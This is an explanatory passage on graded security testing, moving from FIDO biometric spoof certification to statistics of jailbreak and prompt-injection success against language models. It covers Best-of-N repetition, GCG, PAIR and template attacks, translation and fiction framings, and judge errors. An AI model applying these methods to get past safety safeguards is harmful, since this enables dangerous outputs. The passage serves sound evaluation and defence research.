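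An accredited laboratory chooses six Level A types of fake and eight Level B types. It makes one fake of each type for each of 15 people, 210 fakes in all, and tries each fake ten times. That gives 150 attempts per type and 2,100 in total. An attempt can include several captures and should last no more than 30 seconds. The laboratory must also check the quality of the fakes, for example by confirming that they fool a system without a spoof detector, because badly made fakes could make a weak detector look strong.

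The pass marks apply to the IAPAR, so a fake has to get past both the spoof detector and the matcher to count as a success:

| Certificate | Limit for each type | Limit over all types |
|---|---|---|
| Device sign-in, BioLevels 1 and 1+ | 15% (22 of 150) | None |
| Device sign-in, BioLevels 2 and 2+ | 7% (10 of 150) | None |
| Remote identity check by face | 7% (10 of 150) | 4% (84 of 2,100) |

BioLevel 1 and BioLevel 2 products are tested against the same Level A and B fakes, but BioLevel 2 has a stricter limit. The names can confuse buyers, who may mistake the BioLevels for attacker levels. The plus sign means a larger test with genuine users. None of the certificates requires testing with Level C fakes, such as silicone masks.

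The laboratory measures false rejections of genuine users at the same threshold it uses to test the fakes, so a vendor can't pass the spoof test with a setting that would lock out its customers. The limit on false rejections is 5% or 7%, depending on the certificate.

Vendors must also show that the system accepts a stranger at most once in 10,000 attempts, using either the laboratory's test or their own documented data. This false accept rate covers only strangers who show their own face or finger and make no effort to deceive, so it is in effect the attack success rate at a budget of zero. A BioLevel 2 product can meet that limit and still accept a Level A fake in 7% of attempts, which is 700 times the limit for strangers.

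### A low average that fails

Suppose three face systems take the FIDO test, with these invented results:

| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted attempts, paper masks | 45 of 150 | 5 of 150 | 10 of 150 |
| Accepted attempts, each other type | 1 of 150 | 5 of 150 | 10 of 150 |
| Average over all 2,100 attempts | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Worst type | 30% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| BioLevel 1 limit | Fail | Pass | Pass |
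| BioLevel 2 limit | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Remote identity check limits | Fail | Pass | Fail |

System 1 has the lowest average error but earns no certificate because of paper masks. Its results by level are more informative than either of those facts. Its worst error rate is 0.7% against Level A attackers and 30% against attackers who can also make Level B fakes. A defender who expects only printed photographs might reasonably choose it over System 2.

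System 3 shows why the remote identity check has a second limit. It is mediocre against every kind of fake, though not conspicuously weak against any, and an attacker could succeed about once in 15 attempts with whichever kind he has.

### What 150 attempts can establish

If a system accepts 10 of 150 independent attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 12%. The FIDO Alliance accounts for this uncertainty with genuine users by requiring the upper end of an 80% confidence interval to be below the limit. For fakes, it uses the raw count. If it applied the confidence interval to fakes too, the 7% limit would allow about seven successes per type instead of ten. The FIDO Alliance expects vendors to aim well below the limits, since a product that only just meets them could fail by bad luck.

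The attempts are also not really independent, because the laboratory uses each fake ten times. Ten successes could come from one person's fake that always works or from 15 fakes that each work about once in 15 tries. Remote identity checks must limit a user to five attempts, which gives an attacker about a 7% chance of success in the first case and 29% in the second. The pass mark treats both cases the same, although the laboratory's log would show which one occurred. Laboratories normally switch off any limit on attempts during the test, so the certified rate describes a single attempt.

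The same problem affects a test in which no attack succeeds. By the rule of three, 150 independent attempts without a success would put the true success rate below 2%. But if each fake either always works or never does, the test has only 15 independent results per type, and the upper bound rises to about 18%.

### NIST's test of 82 face algorithms

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared 82 prototype face spoof detectors from 45 developers in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023). NIST tested them on ordinary photographs and videos that it had withheld from the developers. The test covered only software that examines images passively, and excluded 3D and infrared cameras and systems that ask the user to respond to a challenge.

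The test covered two attacker goals. In impersonation, the attacker wants the system to take him for someone else, perhaps to get into a bank account. In evasion, he wants to avoid recognition, for example when he enters a casino. The photographs included five types of impersonation attack and nine types of evasion attack. Descriptions of all of them were already public, so developers could have prepared for them.

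Accuracy varied widely with the algorithm, the goal and the type of attack. Several developers' algorithms were good at detecting printed photographs, replays on a screen, protective face masks and flexible silicone masks. Every algorithm had high error rates on other types. These types are a more serious version of the tenth type in ISO/IEC's example, because an attacker using one would not need to know which of the 82 algorithms he faced.

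Some individual results became public through vendors' announcements, which naturally favour the vendor. Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among 'extremely accurate' leaders in NIST PAD test* reports an APCER near zero for that company on printed photographs and screen replays. According to Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification*, only three algorithms kept false rejections of genuine users below 5% in the silicone-mask test. If so, most algorithms rejected many genuine users in order to detect the masks, even though NIST lists silicone masks among the well-detected types. NIST also found that combining several algorithms improved performance, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*.

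All the algorithms processed the same images, so the NIST results are easier to compare than certificates from laboratories that each made their own fakes. But testing on stored images doesn't measure how a finished product performs, since its camera, lighting and instructions to the user may help expose a fake.

More recent opinions differ. Schuckers (2025), in a talk on the FIDO Alliance's work, concluded that spoof detection "is still not a solved problem". In Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance* (2026), Allgrove, of the testing laboratory Ingenium, calls it "fairly mature". Both may be right, if products now handle familiar fakes well but remain weak against others.

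### How far to trust the levels

Graded testing has clear advantages over a vendor's own block rate. Under the FIDO Alliance scheme, an independent laboratory makes the fakes, the FIDO Alliance approves the choice of types, and the laboratory logs every attempt. Two products with the same certificate have met the same limits. But only the vendor may release the laboratory's report to outsiders, so a buyer who sees a BioLevel 2 certificate usually can't tell which type of fake came closest to making the product fail.

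The fourteen types may also be less varied than they seem, because photographs from two models of printer count as two types, as do videos on two models of tablet. A laboratory could fill much of its list with similar types, although the FIDO Alliance's approval is meant to keep laboratories roughly equivalent. Laboratories also give the vendor the recipes well in advance, so the vendor can prepare for some of the test. To offset this, laboratories must tailor four of the eight Level B types to the product's technology, which is a limited form of adaptive attack.

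The scores and limits depend on judgement. A Common Criteria supporting document from Spain's National Cryptologic Centre and the Autonomous University of Madrid gives example ratings to make evaluators more consistent, but BEAT's *Description of metrics for the evaluation of vulnerabilities to indirect attacks* lets the evaluator decide which attacks to rate for a given application. The FIDO limits have changed considerably. A January 2018 draft set a limit of 20% for most types and allowed one type at each level to reach 50%. The FIDO Alliance adopted a 7% limit in 2020 and added the 15% tier a year later.

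An attack's level can fall over time, even if the detector stays the same, because better tools let anyone make fakes that once took an expert. The FIDO Alliance added deepfake videos to Levels A and B in 2023. A video animated from a single photograph with a cheap, easily available tool is now a Level A fake if the attacker shows it to the camera on a screen. The description of Level C still includes animating a photograph with "sophisticated computer vision". An old certificate may no longer cover what a layman can do in a day, so the FIDO Alliance expects to revise the levels. The Alliance doesn't use BEAT's separate scores for finding an attack and repeating it, which would help to show which expert attacks are likely to spread once someone publishes the method.

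Entirely new fakes are harder to deal with. ISO/IEC warns that testers can't assume error rates from one set of fakes apply to another. For fingerprints, differences in material, thickness, moisture and age produce tens of thousands of types of fake. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and the results still wouldn't apply to a new material.

In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a video, often a deepfake, directly into the software. According to its ISO/IEC summary, ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the capture device. For remote identity checks, the FIDO Alliance requires vendors to document their protection against injection, and the laboratory checks the documents without attempting an attack. A certified IAPAR of zero would therefore provide no evidence of protection against injection. Biometric Update's article on Ingenium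 describes injection as the industry's main fear in 2026.

In June 2026, the testing laboratory iBeta launched a separate service for testing defenses against injection attacks, covering attacks up to Level 3 of a European specification, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). An international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, is due in 2027. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that the standard will probably also grade attacks by complexity, giving higher scores to those that are harder to detect and block.

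## How repeated attempts raise the success rate against language-model safeguards

The FIDO tests give an attacker ten tries with each fake face or finger, but someone attacking a language model can write a short program that sends thousands of requests. The model picks each word of its answer partly at random, so it may refuse a request 40 times and comply on the 41st.

Researchers report the attack success rate (ASR) after k attempts, written ASR@k. This is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Plotting ASR@k against k gives a security evaluation curve with the number of attempts as the budget, although attempts can differ a lot in the resources they require.

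### Estimating ASR@k from a larger sample

The obvious way to measure ASR@5 is to try each request five times and look for a success. A tester who has made more attempts than that can get a more precise figure. If c of n attempts at a request succeeded, the share of all possible choices of k attempts that include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With one success in ten attempts, half of all choices of five include the successful one, so the estimate for k = 5 is 50%. The tester then averages the estimates over all requests.

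This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions of the test. If the request's true success rate per try is p, any k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the formula averages over every possible choice of k attempts.

A simpler method puts the observed rate c/n in place of p and computes 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which gives 41% in the example. This estimate is too low on average, because finding one success too few lowers it more than finding one too many raises it. But Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that the unbiased formula works only if n is at least k. A tester with 100 attempts per request can't use it to estimate ASR@1000.

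The attempts must also differ from one another. If a model always gives the same answer to the same text, sending that text 100 times amounts to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking this by dividing the number of distinct responses to a request by the number of attempts. In its main experiments, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00.

### Ten thousand versions of one request

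In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated attempts raised the success rate of an attacker who knew nothing about a model's internals. They took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and sent each one up to 10,000 times with small random changes to the text. They did the same with requests in images and recorded speech, up to 7,200 times each. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers reviewed every apparent success by hand. They counted an answer as a success if it gave relevant harmful information, even if it was incomplete.

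| Model | Text, 10,000 attempts | Images, 7,200 attempts | Speech, 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | Not supported |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

A single attempt with the unaltered text succeeded on 0.6% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none to Gemini 1.5 Pro. The attack also succeeded on 52% of requests to a version of Llama 3 trained with Circuit Breakers, a method that Nasr and colleagues later defeated on every request.

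Over 500 text attempts, random changes raised the attack success rate to between 3.5 and 22 times that of unaltered requests, depending on the model. But the resulting jailbreaks were unreliable, working only about 20% of the time when the researchers sent them again.

All these models are from 2024, and current ones may do much better or worse. The shape of the curves has had a longer life. For most of the models, Hughes and colleagues found that

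−log(ASR@N) ≈ a N^(−b)

where N is the number of attempts and the constants a and b depend on the model and the type of input. This is a power law, in which multiplying N by a fixed amount always multiplies the left side by a fixed amount. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ASR was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. A power law through those two points multiplies −log(ASR) by about 0.53 for every tenfold increase in attempts, so it predicts 88% after 100,000.

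Hughes and colleagues tested such predictions by fitting the law to the first 1,000 attempts and extrapolating to the full number. The average error was 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with a high final ASR, which is more dangerous for a defender than forecasts that are too high.

### Why unequal requests produce a power law

The chance that a safeguard withstands k independent tries of a single request is (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one try succeeds. This falls exponentially with k, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalyzed the data from Hughes and colleagues and found exponential decline on the individual requests. The power law appears only in the average across requests, because some are far harder than others.

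The Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe such differences. Its density at p is proportional to

p^(α − 1) (1 − p)^(β − 1)

and its mean is α/(α + β). With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the mean success rate is 10%, but few requests are close to the mean. About half have a rate below 0.1%, while about 8% succeed on more than half of all tries.

To find the share of requests that survive k tries, one averages (1 − p)^k over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^k gives another density of the same form, with β + k in place of β, so the average has an exact formula:

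1 − ASR@k = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + k) / (Γ(β) Γ(α + β + k))

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the formula reduces to a product of k terms:

(1 − 0.1/1) × (1 − 0.1/2) × (1 − 0.1/3) × … × (1 − 0.1/k)

Each term is the probability that the next attempt at a request fails, given that all earlier attempts at it failed. The first attempt succeeds on 10% of requests, but the tenth succeeds on only 1% of the requests that remain, because earlier attempts have already succeeded on most of the easy ones.

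| Attempts per request | ASR@k if every request has a 10% rate | ASR@k if rates follow Beta(0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 41% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 53% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% |

A single-try test would give the same result in both columns, as it did for the two filters that each stop 90% of attacks.

For large k, the fraction of requests that still fail after k attempts, which is 1 minus the attack success rate (ASR), approaches a constant times k^(−α). In the example, each tenfold increase in attempts succeeds on about a fifth of the requests that had failed until then. This matches the power law that Hughes and colleagues observed, at least when the ASR is high, because −log(ASR) is then almost equal to 1 − ASR.

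Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1), whether or not the distribution is Beta. The hardest requests therefore determine the shape of the curve at large budgets. This also explains why the curve for Llama 3 8B, an exception in the original data, fell faster than any power law. All 159 requests succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so no group of extremely hard requests slowed the decline.

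*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the attack follows a clean power law. Halder and colleagues had reported that the law gives way to exponential behaviour at large N, and *Escaping Alignment* attributes the change to the limited size of the data sets. This is plausible because any finite list has a hardest request, and once nearly all the others have succeeded, the average success rate follows that request's exponential curve.

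A fitted Beta distribution assumes that no request has a success rate of exactly zero. If some do, the overall success rate levels off below 100% as attempts increase. A request that fails 10,000 times in a row could be impossible to break, or by the rule of three it could still have a success rate of up to 0.03% per attempt. Hughes and colleagues suggest that enough attempts may eventually break any request, but they say that confirming this would take much larger tests.

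### Forecasting from 100 attempts

Feng and colleagues used the Beta distribution to forecast what an attacker could achieve with more attempts than the tester can afford. They try each request n times, find the values of α and β that best explain the number of successes, and then apply

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

In the Beta(0.1, 0.9) example, ASR@100 is 41%, so the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.59 × 0.1^0.1, or 53%, which is correct. Simply replacing p with c/n would still give about 41%, because it treats a request with no success in 100 tries as impossible and one with a single success as almost certain to succeed within 1,000.

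The test of this method used the 159 HarmBench requests, three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. Forecasts of the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts (ASR@1000), made from 100 attempts, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. The largest error among the twelve combinations was a forecast of 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%.

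Which attack worked better also depended on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that uses a specially trained model beat random text changes on the first attempt, but the random changes were ahead by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had a success rate of 93%, compared with 75% for the trained model. A developer who compared only single-attempt success rates would have prioritized the wrong attack for defending against someone who keeps trying.

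Feng and colleagues stress that the fitted α and β apply only to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests. Changing any of these requires a new fit. The test also extended the curve only tenfold. An attacker who learns from each refusal breaks the assumption that every attempt at a request has the same chance of success.

### Forecasting the one request in 100,000 that works

If none of the 1,000 requests in a test drew out a dangerous answer, a developer may also want to know whether any of the millions of different requests that users will send could. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, approached this by estimating each test request's elicitation probability, the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording a pass or fail. This probability can be well above zero for a request that the model refused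 during the test.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* reports that the highest elicitation probabilities grow predictably with the number of requests. A request's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the behavior being tested. If Q(n) is the level that only one request in n exceeds, then −log Q(n) roughly follows a power law in n. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 has a probability above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. Using natural logarithms, −log Q(n) is 9.21 at n = 100 and 6.91 at n = 1,000, so the tenfold increase in n multiplies it by 0.75. Two more tenfold increases give 3.89 at n = 100,000, which is a probability of about 2%. The paper's method fits a line to the ten highest values rather than to two.

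In the main tests, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. To save computation, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which assumed the probabilities follow a log-normal distribution, were too low 72% of the time.

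If a forecast can be off by a factor of ten, 1% could mean 0.1%, which a developer might accept, or 10%, which almost nobody would. Relying on ten values also makes the result sensitive to which requests are in the sample. Because the samples came from the same source as the requests they were meant to predict, the method covers attackers who do what the test did on a larger scale. Jones and colleagues leave out attackers who adapt to the model, as well as changes in how ordinary people use it.

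If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%. Even a perfect forecast for the worst single request would not reveal this combined risk, which Jones and colleagues forecast separately.

### Prompt injection by number of attempts

Language-model developers have begun to publish some results broken down by number of attempts in system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. Several of these results concern prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads.

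Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports attack success rates by setting, number of attempts and whether safeguards were in place. According to VentureBeat, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

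In more than a fifth of the cases, all 200 attempts failed. This would almost never happen if each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, since even ten attempts would then succeed 86% of the time. Either the cases differed greatly in difficulty or the attempts were too similar to count as independent. The single-attempt rate alone would not have shown this, or that an attacker with 200 tries still succeeds more than half the time with the safeguards on.

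In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan. The model scored between two other Anthropic models on the company's own tests of coding and computer use.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports resistance rates averaged over individual attempts. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that planted instructions in outside material, which OpenAI calls indirect prompt injection, up from 96.23% for an earlier model. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions.

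An ASR of 0.21% per attempt is not enough to determine how often a persistent attacker would succeed. If every attempt has the same independent chance, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 19% chance of at least one success. If the attack instead always works in 0.21% of scenarios and never in the rest, 100 attempts at one randomly chosen scenario have only a 0.21% chance of at least one success.

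The test also uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra to resist attacks. Astra may therefore do better on this test than against an attacker who uses different methods.

OpenAI's jailbreak test in the same card is closer to what a defender needs. The attackers talk with the model and adapt their strategy to its answers. Given n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so the result is 1 − ASR@n. OpenAI did not use these attackers to train the model and reports that Astra did better than earlier models. The test covers only the model, without the separate filters that also protect the public service.

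### When two success rates are comparable

Comparing the 78.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 with the 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra doesn't show which model is safer. The first is the share of cases with at least one success in 200 attempts, and the second is the share of single attempts that succeeded. The attackers and tasks also differ.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions for meaningfully comparing attack success rates. The rates must represent comparable quantities, and each must measure its quantity accurately. Comparing a single-try rate with a best-of-many rate fails the first condition, much as comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another would.

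A widely cited comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B failed to account for the number of tries each attack had. The new attack, which varies the settings that control how the model chooses words, had an attack success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for the older one. But the new attack generated 392 responses to each request and counted the best, while the older one generated only one. A request with a 1% success rate per try has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries.

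To measure the settings' own contribution, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. The single-try ASR stayed near 20% under all but the most random settings, but ASR@49 rose as the settings became more random. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed and raised others from a success rate of almost zero to a slightly higher one. The average therefore barely changed, while more requests succeeded at least once in 49 attempts. With fewer success rates near zero, the ASR rises faster over repeated attempts, which is the reverse of the effect in the Beta calculation.

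They also gave Llama 2 7B 160 harmful requests from another study, repeating each one 50 times with no jailbreak and highly random settings. The ASR was 83%. In the other study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% with roughly 50 attempts, and most scored below 60%. The two tests used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but a new attack adds little if it can't clearly beat plain repetition.

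Some of those 160 requests weren't harmful either. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests in the political activities category would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be plainly allowed in two. Answering harmless requests raises a model's ASR without making it less safe.

### How judge errors distort the rate

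The second condition often fails because the judge makes mistakes. Let s be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is then, on average,

t × s + f × (1 − s)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems on which attacks have the same true success rate, 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each system. It counts a share t of the successful attacks as successes, and also a share f of the failed ones. If t is 90% and f is 30% on the first system, the measured success rate is 60%. If t is 76% and f is 16% on the second, the measured rate is 46%, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the second system is safer. A tester can recover the true rate as (measured rate − f) / (t − f), but this requires estimating t and f separately for each system by checking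 the judge against careful human decisions, and few studies report these values.

Repeated attempts greatly increase the share of requests wrongly counted as successes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate that if a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses, and its errors are independent, it will record a success for 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts even if every attempt failed. This is why Hughes and colleagues reviewed apparent successes by hand. The review did not fully correct the results, because their program had often stopped trying a request once the judge recorded a success. If the reviewers then rejected that success, the request counted as a failure even though it had attempts left, which made some curves level off too early.

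In the October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. They used three judges:

- Keyword matching counts any response that contains none of a list of refusal phrases.
- A trained classifier gives each response a risk score and counts scores above 0.5.
- The language model Qwen3-30B checks for a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0, and any other response scores (specific + convincing − 2)/8. Scores above 0.5 count as successes.

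The table gives the ASR over all 150 combinations of request and model for four of the attacks, and the average for all eight.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Fictional story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
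| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranks first of the eight under two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues examined the 50 responses that the classifier's selection step picked for one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such responses contain no refusal phrase but are useless to an attacker.

The Qwen3 judge probably comes closest to measuring what a defender cares about, but nobody had validated it for this task. It accepts far more of the responses to stories and persuasion than the classifier does, so it isn't consistently stricter. Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasive versions of the requests and guided one of the other attacks, so those attacks may have had an advantage when it was the judge.

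The number of attempts also changed the ranking of the attacks. On Vicuna, under the Qwen3 judge, rewriting scored 64% with up to 25 responses per request, and the fictional story scored 32% with one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five responses per request, the story scored 66% and rewriting 16%. They had also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so its drop may come partly from having fewer starting points. The gap of 25 requests out of 50 is too large to be due to the choice of requests, but they ran each version only once and claim no statistical significance.

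The story's success rate rose from 32% to 66%, which is consistent with some requests being easier than others. If all 50 requests had been equally easy, five independent attempts would have raised the rate to about 85%.

In a final experiment, the researchers sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, with no attack and at the default randomness of Ollama, a common program for running open models. On a single try, no request had succeeded under any judge. After 100 tries, the attack success rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the Qwen3 judge. One of the researchers read the responses and informally estimated the true rate at about 42%. Some responses that passed the automatic judges were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

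## Plotting attack success against the attacker's computation

Counting attempts ignores how much computation each one takes. Sending a request in a ready-made disguise takes one query to the model, while a single step of an optimisation attack can take more than a hundred trial runs. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) object that the attack success rate (ASR) at a fixed number of queries hides this difference, so they count the attacker's computation instead.

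The idea comes from classical security, where a system's work factor is the computation needed to break it. A cipher with a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible keys. An attacker who tried them all would find the right one, but nobody has enough computing power to do that. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that language models need a similar measure, because a defender who can't stop every attack may still be able to make attacks take more computation than they are worth.

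In the paper's opening example, one model complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and another complies on the tenth. Both have an attack success rate of 100% after ten attempts. A plot of success against attempts would already distinguish these two models, so the case for counting computation has to rest on comparing attacks that use different amounts of computation per attempt.

### Counting the operations

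The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication. A TFLOP here is 10¹² of them. A language model with N parameters takes about 2NL FLOPs to process L tokens, the short pieces of text that it reads and writes. The study covers three kinds of attack:

- A template attack, called JailBroken, puts the request into one of eight ready-made disguises, chosen at random for each attempt.
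- In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request after each failure, taking the target's reply into account.
- GCG adds a string of tokens to the request and improves it one token at a time. It uses gradients, so the attacker needs a copy of the model.

After every step, a judge model with 8 billion parameters decides whether the answer is harmful. The costs per step are

template = 2 × N(target) × L(answer) + 2 × N(judge) × L(judge's input)

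PAIR = template + 2 × N(attacker) × L(attacker's text)

GCG = template + 131 × 2 × N(target) × L(request and added string)

The 131 consists of 128 candidate strings and an allowance of 3 for the gradient. Ehghaghi and colleagues give typical lengths of about 250 tokens for the answer, 2,000 for the judge and 100 for the request. At these lengths, a template attempt on an 8-billion-parameter model takes 36 TFLOPs and a GCG step takes 246.

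The judge uses about 90% of the computation in that template attempt. A real attacker could avoid this computation by reading the answer himself.

The totals in the results table also seem too low. GCG reaches a 50% success rate on one 8-billion-parameter model after 59 TFLOPs, about a quarter of what the formula gives for a single step. The stated lengths may be in characters, which could explain the gap because a token is about four characters long. Such an error might not change the rankings, but converting the published totals into hours or money would be unreliable until it is resolved.

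### The risk-compute curve and its summaries

For each limit of λ steps, Ehghaghi and colleagues record two quantities:

R(λ) = the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within λ steps

C(λ) = the average computation per request, with each attack stopping at its first success

Plotting R(λ) against C(λ) gives the risk-compute curve. "Risk" means the attack success rate (ASR) per attacked request, and doesn't include how much harm an answer could do. The horizontal axis shows the average compute used, not the maximum allowed. If half the requests succeed at the first step and the others never do, an attacker who allows ten steps uses 5.5 steps on average, but ten on each request that fails.

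They summarise the curve in three ways. The computation to reach 50% risk, C₅₀, is the lowest C(λ) at which R(λ) is at least one half. The area under the risk-compute curve is

CAURC = ∫ R dC

which they approximate by joining the measured points with straight lines. Average efficiency is

AE = CAURC / C_max

where C_max is the average computation at the largest number of steps.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of requests within 10 TFLOPs, 50% within 20, 60% within 30 and 70% within 40. C₅₀ is then 20 TFLOPs. If the curve starts at zero and straight lines connect the points, the area under it is 1 + 3.5 + 5.5 + 6.5 = 16.5 TFLOPs. Dividing by 40 TFLOPs gives an average efficiency of 0.41.

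This 0.41 is an average success rate and has no unit. If every step took ten times as much computation, the area and C_max would both be ten times as large and the result would still be 0.41. The formula therefore can't measure how much success an attacker gets for each unit of computation, although Ehghaghi and colleagues describe it that way.

Their table reports risk per TFLOP, so its figures must come from a different calculation. For a model on which GCG always succeeded, the table gives an average efficiency of 0.0084 per TFLOP, far too low for an average success rate. The figures look more like a success rate divided by computation. In 18 of the 24 cases where an attack reached 50% success on the main benchmark, they are within 10% of 0.5/C₅₀, so they add little to C₅₀ except where an attack never reaches 50%.

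### Ten models and three attacks

The study covers ten open models. Four are versions of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, saved at successive stages of training. Three are different sizes of Qwen2.5. Two are Qwen3-4B and SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. The tenth, Qwen3-8B, is included only to test whether attacks carry over from another model. The study uses 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench. Each attack had at most ten steps, and the researchers repeated every test with ten random seeds.

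These are the HarmBench results, with C₅₀ in TFLOPs and the ASR per request after ten steps:

| Model | GCG, C₅₀ | GCG, ASR | PAIR, C₅₀ | PAIR, ASR | Templates, C₅₀ | Templates, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, before further training | 59 | 100% | 11 | 100% | 9 | 100% |
| Tulu 3, after imitating examples | Not reached | 31% | Not reached | 42% | 52 | 50% |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 521 | 52% | 80 | 75% | 41 | 67% |
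| Tulu 3, final version | 504 | 54% | 72 | 79% | 26 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 20 | 99% | 16 | 99% | 8 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 174 | 81% | 34 | 97% | 13 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 400 | 73% | 39 | 97% | 23 | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reached | 36% | 31 | 98% | 21 | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B SafeRL | 189 | 67% | 45 | 75% | 25 | 83% |

Where an attack never reached 50% within ten steps, Ehghaghi and colleagues write "∞" for the censored result.

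Tulu 3 was hardest to attack after it was trained to imitate example answers. Later training, which rewarded preferred answers and then verifiably correct ones, made it easier to attack. With templates, the ASR rose from 50% to 67% and then to 90%. The ASR alone shows this pattern, but plotting it against computation also shows that the computation needed to reach 50% fell by half.

Extra safety training lowered PAIR's success rate against Qwen3-4B from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. The differences are far larger than the variation between random seeds, and JailbreakBench gave similar results (96% to 74% for PAIR, 28% to 63% for GCG). Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used attacks in ordinary language, while GCG finds strings unlike any in that training. A developer who tested with only one of these attacks would have reported that the training made the model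 safer or less safe, depending on the attack.

The safety training still helps a little against an attacker who can use all three methods. The best of the three succeeds on 98% of requests with the original model and 83% with SafeRL, and the least computation needed to reach 50% success rises from 21 to 25 TFLOPs. The GCG result matters more when the attacker has only that method, or when the defender has already blocked both templates and rewritten requests.

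The average also doesn't show the large differences between kinds of request. With templates, reaching 50% attack success on SafeRL took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime.

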